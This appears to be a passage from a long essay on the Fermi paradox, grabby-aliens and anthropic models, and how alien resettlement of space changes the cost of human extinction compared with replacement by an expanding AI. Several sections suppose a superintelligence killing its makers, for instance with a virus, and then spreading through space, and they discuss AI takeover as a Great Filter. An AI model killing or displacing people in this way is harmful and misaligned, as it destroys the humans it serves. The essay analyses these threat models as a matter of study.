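One example is the ancestor of plants, which acquired its green, light-harvesting parts by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of these amoebas are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have known they existed.

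Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival differently. Complex animals need a lot of oxygen, which took billions of years to build up on Earth. On this view, we arrived about as soon as the planet could support us, and luck had little to do with it.

They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their examples show that a step happening only once on Earth is weak evidence that it is improbable, but they don't show that it is probable. If planets like ours do usually produce intelligence, the lack of any sign of other civilizations becomes much harder to explain. Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from turning into a civilization that fills its galaxy. If the early steps are easy, the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us, and some people think it could be AI.

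### Why AI is a poor explanation for the silence

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys civilizations before they can settle a second planet. He estimates that they are detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation gives 0.01 civilizations for each year that they stay detectable. The galaxy would then contain only one or two at any time, so it would not be surprising that radio searches have found nothing.

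This explains a lack of radio signals from living aliens, but not a lack of machines. An AI that killed its makers would have the same instrumental reasons to spread as any other AI, and Garrett says that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space. His filter therefore has to destroy the AI as well. This could happen in one scenario he describes, where AI in weapons systems escalates a conflict into nuclear war while machines still depend on people. But in another, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers kills them with a virus, and nothing would stop the superintelligence from spreading.

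By his own numbers, the filter would have to stop almost every civilization to explain the silence. A rate of 0.01 civilizations a year comes to 50 million in our galaxy over the past 5 billion years. If 99 percent of them ended with both the makers and their machines dead, 500,000 would be left, most with ample time to cross the galaxy. For us to expect no survivors, fewer than one in 50 million could get through. The Ruins scenario, in which the machines break down soon after the people die, would have to happen almost every time. Recluse would also fit the silence, but only if almost every AI chose to stay at home.

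*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* makes a similar objection to Garrett. It also answers Popov's 2026 argument that people explore space largely for prestige and that a rational AI would have no such motive. What is rational depends on the goal, and an AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or watch rare living planets would have a good reason to send probes. These probes could be small and hard to detect. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. This is good evidence against AIs that surround every star with collectors, but almost no evidence for or against an AI that leaves one small archive in each solar system.

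The silence is therefore a poor guide to whether AI will kill us. If every AI killed its makers and then spread, the sky would look much the same as if the makers had survived and spread. Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about extinction in general. In their model, the absence of settlers lowers the median estimate for how often life begins by a factor of about 10^37, but hardly changes the estimate for how long civilizations last.

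### Civilizations we can't see yet

An AI that spread fast enough could already be on its way to Earth without our having seen it. Suppose one sets out from a galaxy a billion light years away at 80 percent of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the light from its departure takes a billion years to reach us and its probes take 1.25 billion. Astronomers on Earth could see it coming only during the last 250 million years of the journey, and its arrival might wipe them out.

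Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model around this effect. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization stops it. An AI that had killed its makers would qualify. The model needs three numbers:

- *How quickly the chance of a new civilization rises with time.* If evolution must pass *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. They estimate *n* from the Earth's history and use 6 as a middle value, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
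- *How often grabby civilizations appear.* They assume that our own date is a typical one for a civilization that might soon become grabby.
- *How fast they expand.* If they were slow, we should see some of them as huge patches in the sky. We don't, so the model favours speeds above half the speed of light.

Their main argument for grabby civilizations is that humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Some small stars will burn for trillions of years. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce it, so most intelligent life should appear in the distant future. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are here now, because once they fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen early.

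On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold somewhere between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilizations could be more common, but they would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect even one other in the whole history of our galaxy.

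The model depends heavily on hard steps. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are none, our early arrival needs much less explaining, and the case for a deadline weakens. The model also depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. They may not, because they have to orbit so close to stay warm that the star's flares could sterilize them.

### What our own existence tells us

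Estimates also differ because researchers disagree about what to conclude from the fact that we exist. Lukas Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, gives a simple example. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars. Compare three hypotheses about how often they produce a civilization:

| One civilization for every | Expected number in the observable universe |
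|---|---|
| 10^10 stars | 1 trillion |
| 10^20 stars | 100 |
| 10^30 stars | 0.00000001 |

We see no sign of other civilizations, which rules out the first hypothesis, since at least one of a trillion civilizations would surely have got here, but is compatible with the other two. However, space probably extends far beyond what we can observe, and a large enough universe would contain many civilizations exactly like ours under either remaining hypothesis. The second hypothesis gives 10 billion times as many as the third.

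Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies in our situation. If the second and third hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, we should now favour the second by 10 billion to one. Bostrom objects that a philosopher who reasoned this way could settle disputes in physics without an experiment, by backing whichever theory implied more people.

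The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random member of all the observers who exist. It favours hypotheses on which we would be typical, however many observers there are. Sandberg and colleagues use neither principle, which is one reason they estimate such a high chance that we are alone.

Tristan Cook compared the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was at most 0.2 percent with the self-indication assumption and between 64 and 95 percent with versions of the self-sampling assumption. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly relied on the self-sampling assumption when they concluded that other expanding civilizations probably exist. He didn't reach that conclusion when he applied the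 assumption himself, but he would have if he had been certain that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life.

The chance that we are alone could be close to zero or over 90 percent, and better telescopes may not settle the question soon. In one world that fits Cook's model especially well, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a region the size of the observable universe, but the chance that light from any of them will reach us in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million.

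### If we are alone

In the 2014 paper *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane argued that our significance depends on how much else of value there is. Many people feel that the size of the universe makes us insignificant, but rocks and gas have no value in themselves, so adding more of them doesn't make us less significant. If the Earth has the only life in the universe, then most of the value in the universe may be here, and we matter enormously.

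Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that if humans are the only beings who will ever choose between right and wrong, we are responsible for making the universe more just, because nobody else can. Our extinction would then end any chance of that happening.

One objection is that this confuses a share with an amount. Suppose our future is worth 100 units. Extinction would destroy everything of value if nobody else exists, and 1 percent of it if aliens have futures worth 9,900 units, but the loss is 100 units in both cases. Similarly, a child's death is no less bad because there are children in another galaxy. Kahane can accept this, because he is asking what would stand out to someone looking at the whole universe, which does depend on what else exists. It doesn't follow that we have more reason to prevent our extinction if we are alone.

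For some kinds of value, the loss does become larger if humanity is alone. If a thousand civilizations have worked out the laws of physics, losing one of them removes hardly any knowledge of physics from the universe, but if we are the only one, all of it is lost. Human music would disappear for good in both cases.

Another objection is that importance requires effects. People have changed the surface of one planet, which makes no difference to anything a million light years away. Kahane rejected this view in a 2021 paper, arguing that a part can change the value of a whole without physically affecting the rest of it. The view also implies, oddly, that an unconscious AI that filled a billion galaxies with machines for calculating pi would be far more important than every human who ever lived.

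We also don't know how long the universe would stay empty. Even if we are alone now, we may not be the last chance for intelligent life, because other species could evolve later, on Earth or elsewhere, unless a spreading AI prevented it.

Significance can be bad as well as good. If the suffering of people and animals outweighs everything else on Earth, and there is no other life, then Earth is the worst thing in the universe. Pro-extinctionists could therefore accept all of Kahane's reasoning and still want humanity to go extinct.

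### If others would use what we leave

The value of our survival changes in a different way if aliens would settle the space we left empty. Finnveden simulated civilizations spreading at 80 percent of the speed of light and weighted the results using the self-indication assumption. On average, probes from Earth arrived first at only 5 percent of the space they could reach. Without us, other civilizations would eventually have taken 64 percent of that space, and the rest would have stayed empty. The 64 percent figure ranged from about 50 to 80 percent when he varied his assumptions.

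Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) began a series of essays on what follows from this. In a later essay, he measured areas on one of Cook's published graphs and estimated that other civilizations would recover 84 percent or more of the resources humanity would have used. He treats 84 percent as his best guess and Finnveden's 64 percent as the conservative estimate.

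Neither number is a plain forecast. Riché's depends on a dispute about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your action causes, while under evidential decision theory you consider everything your action would be evidence of. In a large enough universe, exact copies of you live on exact copies of the Earth, and your decision to work on preventing extinction is conclusive evidence that they all decide the same. An evidential theorist can therefore treat the decision as one that all the copies make together, which makes the most difference in universes with the most copies.

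Suppose there are two possibilities, each with a 50 percent chance. In the empty universe, people would get all the space they could reach, and nobody would use it if they died. In the crowded universe, people would get 5 percent of it, and others would recover 64 percent of that if they died. Someone who ignores the copies would calculate:

expected human share: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

expected recovery: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.016

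If humanity died out, other civilizations would recover only about 3 percent of what people stood to gain, because nearly all the possible gain is in the case where the universe is otherwise empty. But if a crowded universe would contain 10 billion times as many copies of us, and we count all of them, the empty case hardly affects the result, and the figure rises to about 64 percent.

Riché acknowledges that his conclusion fails for a strict causal decision theorist. For someone who ignores the copies, he puts the recovered share below 50 percent on Cook's model and below 1 percent on Finnveden's. Evidential decision theory is a minority view among philosophers, and even its supporters may hesitate to give unreachable copies so much weight. But the self-indication assumption leads to a similar figure in a different way, by making the crowded universe more probable.

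In a 2023 exchange that Riché quotes, MacAskill said one could reasonably hold that aliens have a 90 percent chance of settling the places we would otherwise have settled, and that their civilizations would be about as valuable as ours. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

Some of our resources would run down before anyone else arrived. Stars like the Sun burn out within about 10 billion years, and the wait could be longer. Riché guesses that this might reduce his 84 percent to about 79. But another species might evolve on Earth and start settling space much sooner, which would raise the figure.

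### Comparing the two kinds of extinction

These estimates make it possible to compare extinction with and without replacement. Let the value of what people would have done with their part of the reachable universe be 1. If people die out and no AI spreads, others recover a share *s* of that space and use it equally well. If an AI replaces people and takes the same space, it produces a value *a*. The losses are

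extinction without replacement: 1 − *s*

extinction with replacement: 1 − *a*

An expanding AI occupies space that aliens would otherwise have used, so *s* disappears from the second line. Replacement is worse whenever *a* is smaller than *s*.

| Share others recover (*s*) | Value of the AI's future (*a*) | Loss without replacement | Loss with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
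| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The values of 0.7 and 0.23 for *a* come from Pressman's argument about the two buttons. If *a* is 0.7, which outcome is worse depends on whether we use Riché's estimate or Finnveden's. If *a* is 0.23, replacement is worse on both estimates. Someone who thinks we are alone should set *s* to 0, and would then prefer any AI successor of positive value to an empty universe.

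Bostrom, Pressman and others who compare AI futures with an empty universe generally leave out *s*. If *s* is high, a worthless AI that spreads does far more damage than one that kills everyone and then breaks down. Riché suggests that developers could prepare for alignment failing by giving early AIs an active preference against settling space, which people could remove later if the AIs turned out to be trustworthy. This would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.16 in the first row of the table, but increase it from 0.3 to 1 in the second, because it would stop a fairly good successor from using space that nobody else wanted.

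It would also mean that preventing nuclear war or an engineered disease does less for the distant future than people have assumed, because others would fill the space we left. On Finnveden's figures, preventing an extinction in which nothing replaces us would be worth 36 percent of what it would be worth if no one else wanted the space. Making AI safe would keep its full value, since an AI that spread would take the space from everyone.

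### What the comparison leaves out

The numbers in the table do not include the harm to the people who would be killed. Even a loss of 0.16 would come with the deaths of 8 billion people, which no alien civilization could make up for. The table is irrelevant to equivalence theorists, who judge extinction only by how people die out.

The comparison also assumes that aliens would use space as well as we would. If they would produce only 90 percent as much value, Riché's 0.84 falls to about 0.76. They might also be cruel. If a galaxy they controlled were as bad as one we controlled would be good, the 0.64 would become negative, and extinction without replacement would lose 1.64. Replacement by an AI that only calculated pi would then be better than extinction without replacement, because the AI would keep the aliens out.

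We can do little better than guess how kind aliens are likely to be, because humans are the only example we can study. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some degree, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suspects that a random species would be less compassionate than ours, because compassion is one of the things we value most and another species would probably put something else first. Other writers point out that any species able to settle space would first have had to learn to cooperate.

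Tomasik also argues in Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* that our choices may matter most if intelligent life is very rare, even though some ways of reasoning from our own existence count against such rarity. If intelligent life is that rare, we would have few competitors for space, so more would depend on what we did with it.

On some views, value doesn't add up across galaxies. An average utilitarian cares about how well lives go on average, so a good civilization makes less difference where there are already many others. Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk implies that average utilitarians should mostly act as if no other expanding civilization will ever come within reach, even if they count their copies. For people who want human singing and human friendships to continue, *s* is close to 0 even in a crowded universe, because nothing aliens did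 with the space could replace them.

Finally, an AI might not take all the space that people would have used. If it takes a fraction *f* and leaves the rest to others, the loss becomes

1 − *f* × *a* − (1 − *f*) × *s*.

With *s* at 0.84, a worthless AI that took half the space would cause a loss of 0.58. The AI in Recluse, which stays on one planet, would cause a loss of about 0.16, almost the same as if it had broken down. An expanding AI might also lose territory to stronger neighbours, or destroy resources by fighting them.

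### What others could learn about us

Aliens who used our part of the universe might never find out that humans could have used it instead. Typical radio signals from Earth are detectable from about 60 light years away, and the strongest deliberate broadcasts from perhaps 5,000. If Hanson and colleagues are right that there is about one grabby civilization for every million galaxies, nobody is close enough to detect either.

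Visitors who arrived in 200 million to 2 billion years would find little trace of humanity on Earth's surface. Mills and colleagues note that if an industrial civilization had existed on Earth hundreds of millions of years ago, its traces might be missing today or hard to tell from natural ones. Even a library buried on the Moon might survive only until the start of that period. The Voyager records might last longer, but they would be very hard to find.

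An AI that carried the human library on its probes would be much better at making us known, since it would meet the aliens and could show them the records. With *s* at 0.84 and *a* at 0, it would also have destroyed more than six times as much value as an AI that broke down on Earth and left us to be forgotten.
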